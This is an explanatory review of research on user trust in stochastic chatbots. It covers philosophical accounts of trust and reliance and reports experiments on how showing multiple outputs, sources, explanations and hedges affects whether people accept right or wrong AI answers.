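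People also lack words for what chatbots do. *Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), describes how people CNTI interviewed in the United States and India resorted to human terms such as "thinking" and "reading". A user who thinks in these terms may mistake a different answer for a change of mind, when the model has only made another random draw.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

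A user can say they distrust a chatbot and still do what it suggests, so researchers need to distinguish trust from reliance. Chien and Danks (2025), in *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, define both terms using philosophy. A person trusts a system if they make themselves vulnerable to it because they have good reason to expect it to support the values they have at stake. Someone who sends a cover letter written by a chatbot without checking every line trusts the chatbot to be accurate and professional. Mere reliance requires only that the system behave predictably. A commuter can rely on a neighbour's noisy car to wake them at seven, even though the neighbour has no obligation to wake them.

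Trustworthiness is a property of a system relative to a particular person and purpose. A system is trustworthy for someone if that person ought to trust it, whether or not they do. An image generator might be trustworthy for a blogger who wants a picture of any appetising sandwich, but not for a café that has to show customers the sandwich it sells.

This account is hard to apply to software, which can't care about anyone's values. Chien and Danks suggest two solutions. We can count the designers, developers and regulators as part of the system and trust the system as a whole. Or we can take the system's behaviour as fixed and ask which users it suits and for what purposes.

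Experimenters mostly ask participants to rate a system's reliability or ability, and record whether they adopt its answers. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. A warning that makes people doubt everything lowers their trust but does not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Not everyone who has seen a chatbot make things up loses trust in it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of these, 49 per cent said that such errors had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a small drop and 31 per cent a large one. Some lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. A few adjusted their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%",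 but put the figure at 70 to 80 per cent when the information had to be correct. The respondents, recruited through the researchers' university, LinkedIn and e-mail, were describing their own trust, so the survey doesn't show whether anyone became better at spotting errors.

### Which variation matters

Chien and Danks ask when variation should count against a system, using the prompt "Show me a grilled cheese" as an example. The generator may change the bread, the kind of cheese and the direction of the cut from run to run. A user who only wants a picture of a grilled cheese sandwich has no reason to mind these differences. The user would care, however, if a run showed a cold, uncooked sandwich, or two slices of grilled cheese with a kitten between them.

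They therefore propose a narrower definition, under which a system is stochastic only if its outputs for the same input vary at or above the level of description that matters to the user, or in ways beyond the user's knowledge. The level of description is roughly the level of detail at which users would state what they want. Someone who asks for "a grilled cheese sandwich" specifies the dish but not the bread, while a baker advertising a new loaf would want to specify the bread too. The same generator could then be stochastic for the baker but not for anyone else.

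Whether a system's behaviour looks random depends partly on what the user knows about it. If a sandwich-making robot stops working in hot weather, an engineer who knows about the fault could predict every failure, but the failures look random to an owner who doesn't. Changes in a chatbot's behaviour after an unannounced model update look random to users for the same reason, even if the company planned the update carefully.

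When variation does matter, it weakens the usual grounds for trust. People learn to trust a system by using it, but if it goes wrong once in 10,000 outputs, a given user may never see it fail. They trust a system because a friend recommends it, but the friend's good results came from different random draws. They trust a doctor because of the role, but a doctor who gave the same patient a different treatment depending on the hour would not be fulfilling that role. Chien and Danks add that people are also inconsistent but can usually signal a change, explain it and take responsibility for it.

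### Hiding the variation, or giving users a dial

A company could hide the variation in a system's answers by storing one answer to each question and giving it to everyone who asks. Chien and Danks accept that this would make the system easier to predict, but they object that users would lose the variety that helps with creative work and might take one of many possible answers for the best or only one.

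Storing the answer to a question about a medicine dose can give users false certainty, though the loss of variety doesn't matter because nobody wants a range of suggestions. The false certainty can be worse than Chien and Danks describe. If a model gets a question wrong in one run out of ten, the stored answer has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every user gets the error and nobody can discover it by asking again.

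The alternative they consider is a control that lets users set how much variation they will tolerate. A single dial would combine variation in how the system interprets the request (what counts as a sandwich) with variation in what it then chooses (how big the sandwich is), so a user could not ask for varied bread but no kittens. Separate dials for each stage would allow this in principle, but users would need to understand every stage, the settings could interact unexpectedly, and some people would conclude from all the tuning that the system was unstable.

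This is a good argument against a temperature dial, but it does not apply to a product that shows several answers and lets the user judge which differences matter, as IBM's design principles recommend. Most of the experiments below test a version of this approach.

Chien and Danks propose looking inside the system and modelling the values there, an approach they call latent value modelling. Users' values shape their goals, their prompts and how they interpret the output. The training data, the developer's safety rules and any hidden instructions added to the prompt also reflect somebody's values and help determine the output. If researchers could estimate the values at each step, they could tell whether the remaining variation threatens anything a particular user cares about.

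They suggest two ways to make these estimates and acknowledge problems with both. Statistical inference from the system's behaviour would need a lot of data and might find hidden factors that do not resemble human values. Changing one part of the system at a time, such as the training data, would be more controlled, but the results are unlikely to apply across the huge range of subjects people discuss with chatbots.

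A further objection is that many failures have nothing to do with values. A model that gives the wrong dose in one run out of 20 may lack the knowledge to get it right every time. Chien and Danks could reply that the user values accuracy and the system fails to support it. But then checking for alignment includes checking for errors, and the simplest way to do that is to run the prompt many times and count the outputs that don't match the user's description. Counting would also show how often the kitten appears, and nobody would have to decide what values to attribute to a set of training images. Modelling the causes would be most useful for very rare failures and untried prompts, where counting doesn't work.

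### Ten answers side by side

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested what happens when people see many answers instead of one. Each of the 19 participants got one question, such as who invented the light bulb or how to keep a healthy work-life balance. They read one answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours. After each display, they filled in questionnaires about trust, mental workload and how human the system seemed. None of these measures differed significantly between the displays.

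This is weak evidence that the displays have no effect, because the study had only 19 participants. By the usual formula for comparing the same people under two conditions, a sample of that size has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. Nearly all the participants were graduate students, many in computer science, who probably already knew that the answers vary.

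The average may also hide changes in opposite directions, since trust should rise when the ten answers agree and fall when they conflict. In the interviews, one participant who saw the same answer to a question about Jupiter ten times concluded that the model was probably drawing on a reliable source. Another, who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, thought, "okay, it has no idea what it's talking about." Several participants compared the answers with each other to check them.

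Some participants took disagreement between answers as a good sign. One thought that differing answers about the light bulb showed how much the model knew, "whether some of the facts are true or not". Another, who had asked for advice, trusted the model more when it gave several suggestions, because some were bound to appeal. That may be reasonable for advice, but for a question of fact it amounts to choosing the answer one likes.

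The logic puzzle shows the danger of trusting the majority answer. Clarissa is the one with an elder brother, because she is the youngest in her family and has a brother, whereas Keira is the oldest in hers and Olive has only a sister. Of the ten answers the paper prints, eight began by naming Keira, though several later contradicted themselves. A participant who counted the opening sentences would have chosen the wrong person.

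### Two or three passages that conflict

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested in a larger experiment whether conflicting answers change what people believe. The researchers asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants answered, then read one, two or three passages that the researchers had edited from GPT-3.5 outputs. Some passages named the United Kingdom, the correct answer, and others named Germany.

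Conflict between passages lowered participants' ratings of the AI's ability by about 0.16 standard deviations. It also raised their scores on three reading questions by about 0.13, but only after a statistical adjustment for factors such as how many passages were correct and which came first. Without the adjustment, the scores were similar. With it, the gain was clear among people who read two passages and absent among those who read three. Participants with two conflicting passages had to think about which to believe, whereas some of those with three chose the answer that most passages gave. One felt confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

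Lee and colleagues also recorded how many people gave up their own answer for the AI's, taking the majority where three passages conflicted. Adding up their figures gives this:

| What people read | Gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one | Gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages that conflicted | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

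When every passage named Germany, all but one of the people who had started with the right answer abandoned it. Disagreement among the passages made people less likely to change their answers, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. So in this experiment, disagreement made people follow the AI less in general but did not help them tell good answers from bad.

These results are tentative because the experiment used one question and some of the groups were small. The final answer also came from one of the reading questions, so some participants may have been reporting what the passages said rather than what they believed.

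### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 US adults answers to hard yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw a single answer to each of eight questions, four right and four wrong, from a fictional assistant called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers had prepared the texts with GPT-4o and the search service Perplexity in the summer of 2024.

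The two middle columns below show their results. The last two columns, calculated from those results, show the share of questions participants would get right with an assistant that was right half the time, as Theta was, and with one that was right 90 per cent of the time.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Score if the AI is 50% accurate | Score if the AI is 90% accurate |
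|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

(Participants agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong by themselves.)

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. The best display still depends on how accurate the assistant is. By the same calculation, sources alone are better than sources with an explanation only if the assistant is right less than about 57 per cent of the time. Above that level, the extra agreement that an explanation produces does more good than harm, provided that people respond in the same way.

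Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may not account for the whole gap. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, which users can't always count on. Some participants took the presence of links as a sign of quality, so fake or irrelevant links could mislead such users.

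Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. Participants agreed with 70 per cent of the self-contradictory explanations and 83 per cent of the consistent ones. They agreed with about 73 per cent of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation.

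The experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people doubt right answers, because none of its right answers contradicted themselves. Only three explanations did, and something else about those questions may have made people doubtful.

In an earlier part of the project, 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT, and nine of them took its explanations as more or less accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this view. The experiments on written reasoning showed that such an explanation may support the answer well and still leave out what produced it.

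Correcting misconceptions about chatbots may make people more alert to contradictions. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos of under five minutes, one presenting language models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. The machine video also described how the models generate text. In an experiment with 604 people that built on Kim's, those who watched the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. The researchers describe the videos' overall effects on reliance as nuanced. In an earlier experiment with 470 people, the companion video led viewers to attribute more mental abilities to language models, such as having intentions.

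### Nine descriptions of one picture

Blind people increasingly use AI to describe pictures, and they can't check a description by looking. Many already compare the outputs of several apps. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that makes this comparison for them. It runs GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times each on the same picture and combines the nine descriptions. One format merges them into a single text that gives the alternatives side by side, for example describing a tabletop as "marble or glass or wood". Another lists what the descriptions agree on, where they disagree, and what only one of them mentions.

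Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried the tool on nine pictures, including a medicine bottle, a map and a room. For each picture, they had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable, whether a false claim, a guess or an opinion. They used a single description for three pictures, a plain list of nine descriptions for another three, and the combined formats for the remaining three.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined formats |
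|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Flagged claims that were false or guesses | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Rated reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Participants were more suspicious and more discriminating with the combined formats than with one description. They flagged 4.9 times as many claims and raised more false alarms. But excluding opinions and irrelevant remarks, false alarms made up about 12 per cent of flags with the combined formats, compared with 22 per cent with one description.

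But the figure of 4.9 exaggerates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so more errors to find. To know whether people had become better at finding errors, we would need to know what share of them they caught. Chen, Iyer and Pavel also chose pictures likely to produce conflicting descriptions. The drop in rated reliability seems justified for those pictures, but might not be for a clear photograph of a mug. And because the tool mixed three models, the results don't separate the effect of seeing several runs from that of seeing several models.

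When participants had nine descriptions to compare, disagreement between the descriptions was the reason for 94 to 96 per cent of their flags. This led to mistakes when a description was merely more thorough than the others. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned the country. An error that appeared in all nine descriptions would have looked like a point of agreement, and one participant said that the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure".

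### Hedges and highlighted words

A product can also show uncertainty within a single answer by colouring the uncertain parts or adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". This is much shorter than a set of alternatives. Kim and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on both methods and concluded that some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on language models appropriately and others do not. Chen, Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which expressions of uncertainty reduced reliance. This reduction is useful only if reliance falls more for wrong answers than for right ones.

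Highlighting based on token probabilities can lead readers to check a harmless word choice and trust a false date. It can mark "began" because "started" was almost as likely, and leave the date unmarked if the model repeats it in every run.

The hedges that models write are often inaccurate too, and the study of picture descriptions shows how they can mislead. When participants saw only one description, they gave uncertain language as the reason for 5 of their 24 flags. One of them judged a chart description to be very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although it had some of the most factual errors in the study. Hedging a few claims could therefore make users less careful about the rest, because they may assume that a claim without a hedge is safe.

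Telling users how many runs support a claim lets them rely less on the model's choice of words, because the number is a count. When Chen, Iyer and Pavel offered participants different ways to express the level of support, five preferred to hear how many runs of each model agreed, four preferred percentages and four wanted no indication. Two chose phrases such as "moderately supported", which others found ambiguous.

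### Doubting the right answers

Sources and the combined picture descriptions seem to have made people doubt wrong claims in particular, whereas conflicting passages made them less willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Outside an experiment, though, answers disagree more often when the model is wrong, so a display that people treat as a general warning may still help.

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 questions, reruns disagree on 90 of the 900 right answers and 70 of the 100 wrong ones. Suppose that users accept 95 per cent of answers when they see no conflict and 70 per cent when they do, roughly as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Suppose also that a standing warning on every answer would reduce acceptance to the same 70 per cent.

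| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 95 | 45 |
| One answer, always with a warning | 70 | 270 |
| Alternatives shown when reruns disagree | about 78 | about 68 |

Showing the alternatives stops about 17 errors and makes users reject about 23 more right answers. The permanent warning stops 25 errors but makes them reject 225 more right answers. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what users do next. If they look up the answer, rejecting a right one wastes a few minutes, while accepting a wrong dose could do far more harm. If they guess instead, they may end up worse off.

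### Time and effort

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer increased the time participants spent by about 11 seconds when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. The extra time therefore went mostly to wrong answers, where checking was needed, perhaps because some people found that the sources contradicted the answer. Participants who opened a source spent about twice as long on a question as those who didn't (2.1 minutes versus 1.1).

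Users find long lists of outputs harder to work through. Thirteen of the 15 participants in the picture study complained that nine separate descriptions were too much, particularly with a screen reader, which reads text aloud from start to finish, so listeners have to remember the earlier descriptions. Eleven ranked the summary of agreements and disagreements first. However, another model has to write that summary, and it can make mistakes. Swoopes and colleagues found no significant rise in workload with ten answers, but they suggest that participants may not have read the answers closely enough to feel one. Lee and colleagues found that a second passage helped comprehension and a third did not, which also supports showing fewer outputs.

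All these experiments used models that are now old. The Nobel passages came from GPT-3.5 in September 2023, the sets of ten from GPT-4, and Theta's answers and the picture descriptions largely from models of 2024 and early 2025. The models' age probably has little effect on how people react to a contradiction, because participants read fixed texts, but it matters more for how often users will meet one. If newer models make fewer obvious errors like the one about Brazil, users will have fewer such clues to the errors that remain, and will depend more on sources and on comparing answers. Each experiment also lasted a single session of at most an hour and a half, so they don't show whether people would still read the alternatives after a month of seeing them every day.
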